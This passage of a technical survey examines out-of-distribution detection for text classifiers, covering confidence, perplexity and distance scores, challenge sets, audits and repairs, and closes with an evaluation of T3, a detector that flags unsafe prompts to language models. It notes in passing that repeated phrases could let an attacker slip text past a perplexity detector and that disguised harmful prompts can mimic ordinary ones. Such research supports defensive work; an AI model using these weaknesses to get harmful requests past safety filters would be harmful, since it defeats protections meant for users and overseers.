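| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5% | 98.7% | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6% | 96.9% | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1% | 77.9% | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9% | 98.9% | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 61.8% | 86.6% | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 78.7% | 94.6% | −22.6 |
| SNLI | Multi-NLI | 75.6% | 96.7% | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 45.1% | 81.2% | +6.9 |
| RTE | Multi-NLI | 55.5% | 81.4% | +2.2 |
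| Multi-NLI | SNLI | 56.1% | 75.7% | −4.4 |
| Multi-NLI | RTE | 76.5% | 68.0% | −8.3 |

MSP was better on both semantic shifts, in the first two rows. Perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, which agrees with the derivation. Another 20 tests used one Multi-NLI genre, such as fiction, as the in-distribution text and another, such as telephone conversations, as the outliers. MSP stayed between 45% and 59% in these tests, while perplexity ranged from 61% to 93%.

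MSP still had an AUROC above 75% on five of the 12 background-shift pairs, the same five where accuracy fell by more than six points. On the pair where accuracy rose most, MSP did worse than guessing. So MSP seems to respond to a new source mainly when that source's text is harder to label correctly. Someone who only wants to stop wrong labels may prefer this to a score that flags every restaurant review, including those the classifier labels correctly.

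The derivation also fits some models better than others. With the large version of RoBERTa, MSP came much closer to matching perplexity at detecting Yelp reviews among IMDB reviews. Arora and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents some background features in addition to semantic ones.

### Logits far from the training data

The thesaurus entry got a higher probability than a typical review because its s was unusually large. In some networks, the probability keeps rising towards 1 as an input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

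A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Multiplying an input by a growing factor moves it outwards along a straight line, which eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between one logit and all the others grows without limit, and the probability of that class approaches 1.

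For example, suppose the logits in the outermost region are 0.2α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. They are equal when α is 10. When α is 50, they are 11 and 7, and the top probability is 0.982. When α is 100, they are 21 and 12, and the top probability is 0.9999. Temperature scaling only delays this increase. With a temperature of 10, the top probability reaches 0.9999 when α is 910.

High confidence far from the training data depends on the network's design, and softmax alone doesn't cause it. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each training example contributes less to the logits the farther it is from the input. Far from all the training data, every logit is close to zero, so the class probabilities are nearly equal.

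In Hein and colleagues' experiments on images, ordinary classifiers gave random noise an average top probability of between 46% and 83%, depending on the training data. Brightening the noise by a median factor of between 1.5 and 28 was enough to raise the top probability to 99.9%. Most of the brightened images contained pixel values outside the permitted range, but after the researchers moved those values back into the range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a probability above 95%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that a specially designed extra class can take probability away from the original classes on inputs far from the training data.

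The theorem doesn't transfer directly to text because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and every token's initial vector comes from a fixed table. Transformers also contain components that the proof doesn't cover, such as attention. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers usually pass the text's vector through a tanh function just before the logits, which keeps every number between −1 and 1 and so limits the logits. But a classifier can still be confidently wrong without enormous logits, since with two classes a gap of 5 between the logits already gives a confidence of 0.993.

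For text, the more important explanation is probably that the final-layer features of outliers overlap with those of familiar inputs. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Pearce and colleagues, which found that this overlap does more damage than logits that grow with distance. Outliers tend to lack the features the network learned to recognise, so their activations are often smaller than usual.

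The same 2026 paper also lists a failure in which the top probability is exactly 1.0 for some familiar and some outlier inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to 1.0 once the top logit leads the others by about 17. MSP then can't rank those texts against each other. A builder can avoid the ties by ranking texts by the difference between the top logit and the log-sum-exp of the rest, which rounding affects much less.

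### Inputs cut down to a few words

A classifier can stay confident after a text has lost the words that justified its label. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from inputs one at a time for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. At each step they chose among the words whose removal would lower the model's confidence least, which they estimated with little computation from the gradient of the output.

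Feng and colleagues tested a model that answered questions about a passage by selecting words from it. In one passage, Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the researchers deleted every word of the question except "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

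The questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and the second sentence of each pair in the inference dataset SNLI shrank to an average of 1.5. Confidence on the SNLI examples fell only slightly overall, but in one example it dropped from 0.977 to 0.706 when "dancing" was the only word left.

People labelled the reduced text less accurately than the model did. Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers SNLI pairs that the model had labelled correctly. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, the workers' accuracy was 76% with the full text and 28% with the reduced text. The drops for the other two labels were smaller. When workers compared the reduced inputs with versions cut at random to the same length, they preferred each about half the time.

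The order of the deletions hints at what the model relied on. In another passage, the Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Without that word, the question no longer identified a team, but the model still answered Stanford with almost unchanged confidence. Presumably words such as "where" and "practice" were enough to find the answer in most training passages, so the model had little need to learn to use the team name.

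Feng and colleagues attribute the confidence to training, which never rewards low confidence on meaningless inputs. Overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, because models saved early in training behaved similarly. When they fine-tuned the models to spread their probability on reduced inputs, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on normal questions didn't fall. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs didn't have this benefit.

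These inputs came from a search for the worst case, so they don't show how often real users would trigger the problem. The models also predate BERT. But the reduced SNLI sentences didn't affect only one network, since a second one with a different design gave the same prediction 81% of the time. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where a fragment such as "superb" could plausibly keep its label in any kind of text.

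### Challenge sets and repeated phrases

A challenge set usually keeps the shortcut, as input reduction does, but changes the correct label instead of removing the evidence for it. A well-known shortcut for inference classifiers is to predict that one sentence follows from another when they share most of their words. The challenge set HANS contains pairs for which this prediction is wrong, similar to "The singer was thanked by the pilot" and "The singer thanked the pilot".

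Arora and colleagues used eight challenge sets as outliers. The in-distribution text was IMDB for the edited film reviews and Multi-NLI for the rest. The table gives AUROCs.

| Challenge set | How it differs from ordinary text | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | High word overlap, but the second sentence doesn't follow | 55.0% | 98.3% |
| Antonyms | An opposite replaces one word, so the sentences conflict | 55.3% | 4.5% |
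| Numerical reasoning | The label depends on quantities | 75.8% | 27.5% |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 51.6% | 19.6% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added once to the second sentence | 61.7% | 42.4% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added once to the second sentence | 60.5% | 44.5% |
| Spelling errors | One misspelt word | 57.7% | 43.9% |
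| Edited film reviews | The fewest changes that reverse the sentiment | 63.7% | 53.5% |

MSP performed close to chance on most of these sets. On HANS and the antonym pairs, the shared words still raise the same logit, so the classifier can be wrong with its usual confidence. But a low AUROC isn't always evidence of confident errors. One misspelt word rarely changes the correct label, so a good classifier should stay confident in that label.

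Perplexity did very well on HANS, probably because the template-generated sentences have an unusual style and vocabulary rather than because they contain a trap. A logistic regression trained with labelled outliers could separate HANS from Multi-NLI perfectly using only word counts. If a user wrote a natural sentence pair with the same trap, its perplexity might well be ordinary.

Perplexity does far worse than guessing on the antonym pairs. In more than 95% of comparisons between an antonym pair and an ordinary pair, the ordinary pair had the higher perplexity, because the second sentence of an antonym pair repeats most of the first. After "She loves the old house by the river", a language model gives high probabilities to most of the words in "She hates the old house by the river" because it can copy them. An ordinary Multi-NLI pair has less overlap, so its second sentence is harder to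 predict.

The length-mismatch set shows the same effect more crudely. Suppose every word in an ordinary 20-word text has a probability of 0.05, which gives the text a perplexity of 20. Repeating "and true is true" five times at the end adds another 20 words. If the first four have a probability of 0.05 and the other 16 have 0.9, the text's perplexity falls to about 6.3. The added words are nonsense, but they make the text look more familiar. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get text past this kind of detector.

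A builder could flag unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high. That would probably catch many antonym pairs, but the allowed false alarms would have to be divided between low and high scores. It wouldn't help much with the edited film reviews. Even the word-counting classifier with labelled outliers reached only 77.5% on those, because the edits leave most of each review unchanged.

### What the encoder leaves out

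Distance scores fail when the encoder gives an outlier a vector like those of the training texts, as in the two-coordinate example without b. The clearest demonstrations use images. In the 2025 critique introduced earlier, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The training task hadn't required the network to represent the difference between cats and dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

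Confidence scores can fail on the same kind of outlier. Li and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks, with confidence in much the same range as for real trucks. The network evidently distinguished trucks from cars partly by features that dogs share with trucks.

In text classifiers, information about where a text came from often fades between the first layers and the last, partly because of fine-tuning. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) computed a distance-based score at every layer of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Outliers stood out from the first layer onwards. SST-2 sentences and Yelp reviews then became more like the training text in the deeper layers of a classifier trained on IMDB reviews, while news articles stayed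 distinct.

A score from the second layer had AUROCs between 86% and 100% on nine pairings of reviews and news. The final probabilities were less reliable. The outliers got low probabilities on some pairings, but a BERT classifier of news articles was quite confident about film-review sentences from SST-2. All the outliers came from different datasets than the training data, often with very different text lengths, so the results don't show that the second layer can detect a new class from a familiar source.

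Texts that an attacker has altered show nearly the opposite pattern. Chiang and Lee tested four attacks that swap words for synonyms until the classifier's label changes. The altered texts looked ordinary through about the first nine layers and became unusual only near the end. The classifier also tended to give them low probabilities, and MSP distinguished them from unaltered texts with AUROCs between 75% and 98%. The low probabilities make sense if the attack stops as soon as the text crosses the boundary between two labels, where the classifier is unsure. The thesaurus entry, by contrast, lies far from the boundary.

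The classification layer may discard evidence of novelty that the encoder kept. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) examined this loss and applied detection methods from computer vision that try to recover the evidence. They gave no substantial improvement when the task was sorting scientific abstracts by subject. This result doesn't rule out such a loss in text classifiers, but it gives builders little reason to expect an easy gain from correcting for it.

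### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Based on failures like these, Li and colleagues argue that neither confidence nor distance measures whether a text comes from a different distribution, and that refining either score cannot fix this. Most of the supporting experiments use images.

One study divides the failures of distance scores into two kinds. In one kind, the features of outliers and familiar inputs overlap, so no distance can separate them. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both groups and treated its remaining error as unavoidable. On a difficult set of photographs, this error was more than five AUROC points even with the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

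In other cases the features do differ, but only in a few directions, and a distance score that adds up every direction hides the difference. Li and colleagues used the outliers themselves to decide how many of the main directions of variation to keep, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one outlier set made the detector worse at finding others, so a builder can't choose them without knowing which outliers the detector will encounter.

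Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. Many in-distribution photographs show several objects and could correctly take several labels, so the classifier has low confidence in any one label. Scores based on the logits separated these photographs from outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, and detection was close to chance.

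The text experiment is the BART test described earlier, in which the confidence scores accepted about 95% of SNLI pairs. For QNLI, which comes from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, the paper's detailed results give an acceptance rate of 83% to 88%, although its main text gives a figure above 92%.

The SNLI figure is weaker evidence than it looks. SNLI and Multi-NLI use the same three labels, and Arora and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier still had an accuracy of 80.4% when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, so high confidence was often justified. QNLI is more relevant because its pairs come from a different task.

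Switching from a classifier to a model of the training data, such as the language model behind a perplexity score, doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues show this with an example in which each data point is a single number. Familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The most accurate model of the familiar data gives the highest probability to 0, so it ranks numbers by their distance from 0, with an AUROC of about 86%. A model whose mean is wrongly set far below 0 ranks larger numbers as more outlying and reaches 92%. If the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model would score 8% and the accurate one would still score 86%. The best model for detection therefore depends on the outliers, and the familiar data contain no information about them.

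These detectors still succeed in many tests. Balachandran measured Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings of an SST-2 classifier and got an AUROC of 92.7% for newsgroup posts and 94.0% for AG News. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as outliers, the AUROC was 99.9%. The 99.9% in the SCOPE tests, with film reviews and translation sentences, is another example. A score can measure something other than what its builder intended and still give the right answer nearly every time, as long as the outliers also have unusual features.

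Far outliers usually remain distinguishable in the hidden representations, because they differ from the training data in many ways at once and the encoder is unlikely to discard all of these differences. Pretraining on a large general corpus helps because it teaches the encoder to represent much more than it needs to predict sentiment. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection. Their strongest examples are small networks trained only on the classifier's own classes, but most text classifiers today are not built this way.

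A detector can work well on distant outliers and still miss near ones, which resemble the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a study of image classifiers trained on a single kind of picture, reports a detector with an FPR95 (lower is better) of 1.09% on outliers from other domains and 81.21% on unseen classes from the same domain. The paper attributes the difference to features that the unseen classes share with the familiar ones, and calls the detection of such classes largely unsolved.

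Li and colleagues estimated the unavoidable error from features near the end of the network, so their estimate applies only to detectors that use those features. An earlier layer may still contain a difference that the last layer has lost, as Chiang and Lee's second-layer results suggest for changes of source. A builder with access to the whole model can try other features.

### Signals that only a labelled comparison finds

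Even when the encoder preserves the difference between in-distribution text and outliers, a detector trained only on in-distribution text may not detect it. In Balachandran's study of RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups, one version of the classifier was trained without the Mac hardware newsgroup, whose posts then served as outliers. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of both in-distribution and Mac posts separated the two with an AUROC of 88.2%. Detectors trained without the labelled Mac posts scored between 51% and 60%.

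The reader and the best of those detectors used the attention-head measurements described earlier. Results were similar with ordinary embeddings, where a supervised reader scored 91% and the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours scored 57%. So the vectors that a builder would normally save contained the information.

Balachandran explains the gap with a short proof about Mahalanobis distance. If outliers have the same spread as familiar texts and differ only in their mean, the detector's AUROC depends on how far the mean has shifted, measured in units of that spread, but not on the direction of the shift. A supervised reader, however, learns the direction from the labels and can ignore all the others.

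When outliers differ from familiar texts in only one of many coordinates, ranking texts by that coordinate can detect outliers much better than Mahalanobis distance does. Suppose familiar vectors have 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and outliers differ only in having one coordinate that is higher by 2 on average. Ranking texts by that coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 92%. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations from the familiar mean in all 100 coordinates. It averages 100 for familiar texts and 104 for outliers, but its standard deviation within each group is about 14, so the AUROC is only about 58%.

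The same reasoning applies to other detectors that learn only from familiar text. Familiar text alone doesn't show which direction matters, or whether an unusually low score is as suspicious as an unusually high one. Arora and colleagues' word-counting classifier suggests a similar gap in a simpler representation. With labelled outliers, it had an AUROC of at least 96% on all 12 background shifts, including those where MSP was close to guessing. But it did worse than MSP on the unseen HuffPost classes (72.0% against 78.9%), so labelled examples don't guarantee a better result when the representation is too crude.

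The Mac group was an extreme case. In most of Balachandran's tests with near outliers, the supervised reader beat the best detector without outlier labels by 2 to 10 points, and for the house numbers its lead was almost zero. An earlier version of the paper reported that the lead grew as outliers became more similar to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79 between the lead and the outliers' distance from that data. Balachandran withdrew the claim after noticing that the distance measure was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035. A builder therefore can't estimate the lead from how similar the outliers look, and needs some labelled examples of the kind of outlier they expect to measure it.

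## Finding confident errors and testing the repairs

Labelled outliers show how well a detector separates sources or classes. They can also show which wrong labels the detector misses, which matters more to people who use the labels.

### An audit in four steps

1. Draw a random sample of outlier text and have people label it without seeing the classifier's answers. If no available label fits a text, any label from the classifier counts as wrong.
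2. Run the classifier and the detector at the threshold used in service. Count how many right labels and how many wrong ones the detector accepts and rejects.
3. Sort the accepted errors by the probability the classifier gave them, highest first.
4. Read them from the top and group them by cause.

Suppose a film-review classifier receives 1,000 restaurant reviews and mislabels 200 of them. The detector rejects 500 reviews, including 120 of the errors.

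| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 420 | 380 | 800 |
| Wrong label | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 60% of the errors by rejecting half of the reviews, but rejecting half at random would have caught about 50%. The error rate among accepted reviews falls only from 20% to 16%, and the detector rejects about three correct labels for every error it catches.

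The sample is large enough to distinguish this small benefit from no benefit. The error rate is 24% among rejected reviews and 16% among accepted ones, a gap of about three standard errors. With 100 reviews in the same proportions, the gap would be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

### Reading the accepted errors

The builder can count an error as confident if its top probability exceeds the median on held-out film reviews. If 50 of the 80 accepted errors exceed that median, no MSP threshold can reject those 50 without also rejecting at least half of ordinary film reviews. The other 30 may be easier to catch, especially if the current detector uses only distance.

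The causes described in the previous section call for different responses.

| What the reader finds | Quick check | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No available label fits | Count how many of these texts share a subject or purpose | A new class, or an "unknown" class |
| One phrase seems to decide the label | Replace the phrase and see whether the label changes | Training texts in which the phrase goes with another label |
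| The nearest training texts mean something different | Find the nearest neighbours at another layer or in another encoder | The layer or encoder that separates them |
| People disagree about the right label | Ask a second annotator | Clearer labelling rules |

After choosing a repair, the builder should repeat the audit on a new sample, because a repair designed around these 80 errors will look better on them than on other errors.

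### Risk and coverage

The audit covers one threshold. *Coverage* is the share of texts that the system labels, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them, so the restaurant example has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 16%. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets the goal of maximizing coverage while keeping selective risk below a chosen limit. Rejecting more texts usually lowers selective risk, but can raise it if most of the rejected texts were labeled correctly.

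The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the average selective risk over all coverage levels. Suppose a classifier labels five texts and the detector ranks them from most to least trustworthy. In that order, the labels are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting one text, then two, and so on gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. If both errors came last, the average would be 0.13, the lowest possible with two errors in five texts.

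That average includes thresholds that nobody would use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of when language models should abstain from scientific questions, therefore also gives the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. These figures are more useful to a service that can't reject half its traffic.

AUROC can't replace the curve. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that AUROC doesn't reflect how many errors the classifier makes, even when it measures how well a score separates right labels from wrong ones. AUROC for outliers also doesn't measure whether the classifier's labels are right.

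The SST-2 classifier described earlier has an error rate of 5.9% on an equal mixture of film sentences and Yelp reviews. A perfect outlier detector, with an AUROC of 100%, would reject all the Yelp reviews, halving the coverage and raising the error rate on the remaining inputs to 6.2%.

The result is very different when outliers belong to an unseen class. Suppose the classifier mislabels 45 of 900 familiar texts and all 100 outliers. Its error rate is 14.5%, and a perfect outlier detector would lower that to 5% at 90% coverage. The curve therefore depends on the share of outliers in the test, which should match the share expected in use.

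### Adding confidence to distance

A confidence score and a distance score may miss different out-of-distribution texts, so a natural repair is to add the two scores. The builder first standardises both to a common scale, as in GNOME.

Suppose each detector flags texts that score above 1.64, which about 5% of familiar texts do, and a new text scores 1.3 on both, so neither flags it. If the scores vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the text's total of 2.6 is 1.84 standard deviations above the mean and the combined detector flags it. If the scores always rise and fall together, the sum has a standard deviation of 2. The total is then only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the combined detector doesn't flag the text because the second score adds no information.

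In a 2025 critique, Li and colleagues tested the sum of MSP and Mahalanobis distance on images. The sum beat each score alone for some classifiers when the outliers were texture images, but had no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or near outliers. ViM, which combines features with logits, was also inconsistent. The logits and the distance are both computed from the classifier's final hidden representation, so both scores fail when an outlier's representation matches that of a familiar input.

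GNOME offers related evidence for text, although it adds distances from two encoders instead of adding confidence to distance. When Chen and colleagues added the distances without first putting them on a common scale, the miss rate rose from 36.9% to 44.0% on new sources but fell from 36.1% to 33.3% on unseen classes. Combining the encoders' vectors before computing a distance raised the miss rate on unseen classes by about 20 points. Adding scaled scores is a reasonable starting point, but GNOME's benefit depends on a second encoder that keeps information the first one lost.

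### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states help to detect wrong answers when a detector already uses everything available from the output.

They gave two cybersecurity tasks to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the open-ended task, the model had to name the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice. The baseline for detecting wrong answers combined the prompt, the answer, its length and format, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated answers. The researchers then added a score from a classifier trained on hidden states. The table gives the AUROCs.

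| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 98.9% | 94.4% | 99.1% | 0.2 |
| Llama, open-ended | 97.1% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 82.0% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 2.9 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 6.0 |

In the multiple-choice rows, the baseline used only the text of the chosen option. Llama often explained its choice, and including the full response raised its baseline to 76.9% and cut the gain to 3.9 points. The paper's headline gains are these 3.9 points (0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1) and about 0.004 for the open-ended task.

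Hidden states were most accurate on the open-ended task, but they also added least to the baseline there. One reason is that they partly repeat information already in the output. For Qwen, the catalogue numbers in the answer were enough for an AUROC of 98.3%. The other reason is that the baseline was already at 98.9%, which left only 1.1 points to gain. A better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised their AUROC when used alone from 94.4% to 97.8%, but the gain from adding them to the baseline grew only from 0.16 to 0.43 points.

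A gain of 0.43 points can still matter when the score is already near its maximum. Here it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs by more than a third, from 1.1% to 0.7%. A builder would need the risk-coverage curve to see whether that changes the error rate at a usable threshold.

A weak baseline can make a new score look more valuable than it is. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapted two outlier scores to detect wrong answers from a small Llama model. On commonsense questions, the scores had AUROCs of 66% and 69%, versus 63% for perplexity. The tasks differ from the cybersecurity ones, but a comparison with perplexity alone doesn't show how much these scores would add to a fuller set of output signals.

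These studies examined wrong answers on standard questions, not outliers. The equivalent test for an outlier detector is to fit it with and without the new score, then compare both versions on the same held-out outliers.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several classifiers trained from different random starts. If one gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5, so a confident error by either one becomes an uncertain prediction. If both wrongly give it 0.99, the average is also 0.99 and the error stays confident.

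Chen and colleagues tested ensembles of RoBERTa classifiers on text. They also tried dropout, which runs one classifier several times, with a different random set of units switched off each time. The table gives miss rates.

| Score | Encoder runs | New sources | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, one classifier | 1 | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| MSP, five classifiers | 5 | 88.4% | 48.8% |
| MSP, dropout | 5 | 85.9% | 55.6% |
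| Mahalanobis, one classifier | 1 | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Mahalanobis, five classifiers | 5 | 80.6% | 30.1% |
| GNOME | 2 | 36.9% | 36.1% |

The ensembles barely helped with new sources, but they did help with unseen classes, where an eight-point improvement for MSP might justify the extra computation. All five classifiers started from the same pretrained encoder and learned from the same examples, so they probably made many of the same errors.

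In one image test from *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), most of the 16 methods accepted nearly all the outliers. An ensemble was one of two exceptions.

Li and colleagues also object to ensembles in principle. Disagreement between classifiers reflects uncertainty about what the training data implies. More data reduces that uncertainty, so the disagreement disappears even though outliers remain. They demonstrated this on images with a related method that estimates a distribution over the final layer's weights. As the training set grew, the method got worse at detecting outliers, and its performance approached that of a single classifier.

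### An "unknown" class

Adding a class for everything else gives the classifier a correct label for outliers and encourages the encoder to keep features that the original labels don't need. In the earlier two-coordinate example, training on reference text labelled "unknown" would reward the encoder for computing *b*, the coordinate that identifies the thesaurus entry. This training wouldn't help the classifier detect an outlier with an ordinary value of *b*.

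Li and colleagues showed this dependence with images. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The CLINC150 results described earlier fit the same pattern, since genuine out-of-scope queries and mixtures of known intents worked better as training examples than public sentences. An unknown class is therefore most useful when the audit finds recurring kinds of unsupported text. The builder should keep some of these kinds out of training to measure how the class handles new ones.

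### Larger models and richer training

A larger model with broader pretraining can represent more of the differences between familiar text and outliers. On images, Li and colleagues found that MSP missed 83% of near outliers with a small network and 56% with the largest one they tested. Some gains from scale may simply come from pretraining on data from the same source as the outliers. Detection improved sharply for models pretrained on images from the same collection as the outliers, although their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

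Model size alone didn't improve detection in Chen and colleagues' text tests. Using Mahalanobis distance without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large missed 83.6% of texts from unseen classes, compared with 70.7% for RoBERTa-base. After fine-tuning, the rates were almost equal, at 34.6% for RoBERTa-large and 33.9% for RoBERTa-base. The much larger LLaMA models discussed earlier improved with size on banking requests, so the effect of size depends on the model family and the kind of outlier.

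Another option is to change what the encoder learns. In *VI-OOD*, Zhan, Liu and Wu (2024) train a text encoder to predict the label and to reconstruct a weighted mixture of its own layers. Reconstruction trains the encoder to keep information that the labels don't require. They report that this improves several existing outlier scores, particularly Mahalanobis distance.

The method came from a test on RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on film reviews and given newsgroup posts as outliers. All four scores in the test worked best around the middle of the model's 24 layers, and maximum softmax probability (MSP) was much worse by the last layer. Someone building a detector can check the middle layers before trying a new training method.

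### Outlier exposure and its cost

Outlier exposure directly targets confident errors by training a classifier to assign low confidence to its predictions on auxiliary text. This training can also lower the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs that it used to label correctly, or make it mislabel them.

Li and colleagues measured this drawback on images. They trained a classifier on ten classes, using pictures from other classes as the auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the auxiliary pictures. Accuracy on familiar classes also fell, and it fell by more than 10% on changed versions of those classes, such as noisy pictures.

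The equivalent risk for text is that a film-review classifier trained to be unsure about Wikipedia gets worse at labelling restaurant reviews. The text experiments described earlier mostly measured detection, so they don't show how large this loss would be. A builder can measure it by comparing the classifier's accuracy on labelled restaurant reviews before and after outlier training.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) applies risk-coverage curves to text. Its detector learns from synthetic outliers and decides which texts a Llama 2 classifier should label. It had the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve among the methods compared. This supports using synthetic outliers to reduce errors, but builders still have to test the detector on real outliers, which the synthetic ones may not resemble.

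### Safe prompts as the familiar text

*Trust The Typical*, published in February 2026, applies outlier detection to language model safety. Its detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 prompts that the researchers treat as safe, mostly from public collections of instructions and conversations. It flags prompts that differ from these and needs no harmful examples for training.

T3 converts each prompt into vectors with three sentence encoders and computes four numbers from each vector. For the first two, it checks whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any safe reference prompt and counts how many of those neighbourhoods contain it. For the other two, it draws a neighbourhood around the prompt, sized using the other test prompts, then checks whether any safe reference prompts fall inside and counts them. A simple model fitted to safe prompts turns the 12 numbers into an outlier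 score.

The paper's FPR95 figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. The paper defines FPR95 the other way around, as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the reported FPR95 is 4.35%. This matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones.

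On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the better of T3's two versions had an AUROC of 99.4% and an FPR95 of 2.0%, compared with an FPR95 of 51.7% for Perspective API, the best competing system on that measure. But the safe prompts came from the instruction collections, so T3 could have done well by distinguishing tweets from instructions, and the test doesn't show how many harmless tweets it would flag.

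T3 did much worse on some other collections. On XSTest and BeaverTails, its AUROC was between 58% and 73%, and its FPR95 was between 78% and 88%. When safe and harmful responses came from the same dataset, hh-rlhf, and sometimes differed by a single word, every method performed close to chance. The paper attributes this to toxic language in the supposedly safe half of hh-rlhf, although its appendix lists hh-rlhf among T3's training sources.

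OR-Bench provides a fairer comparison because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark, and the safe ones tend to trigger unnecessary refusals. T3's two versions had AUROCs of 91% and 93%, with FPR95 at 22% and 25%. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful requests, had a lower FPR95 of 15%. T3 evidently detects more than a change of source, but its result here is much weaker than its result on tweets.

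Harmful text that looks ordinary remains a problem because T3 measures how typical a prompt is, not whether it is harmful. A request for a fraudulent email to a customer may look much like one for a legitimate email. The paper's best counterexample is the test with 46 harmful prompts that an attack method had disguised as learners' questions. T3 had an AUROC of 98%, but the safe prompts again came from a different collection, so T3 may have detected the attack's characteristic wording rather than the harm. A stronger test would have the same people write harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects.

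T3's results also depend on which prompts it scores together. When a test contains many similar harmful prompts, they lie close to one another, so the neighbourhoods around them are small and contain few safe prompts. Removing the two numbers that use other test prompts raised FPR95 from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% on four test sets. The higher figures are probably a better guide to performance in practice, because a service that checks one prompt at a time has no other prompts to use, and a batch of live traffic may contain only one harmful prompt.
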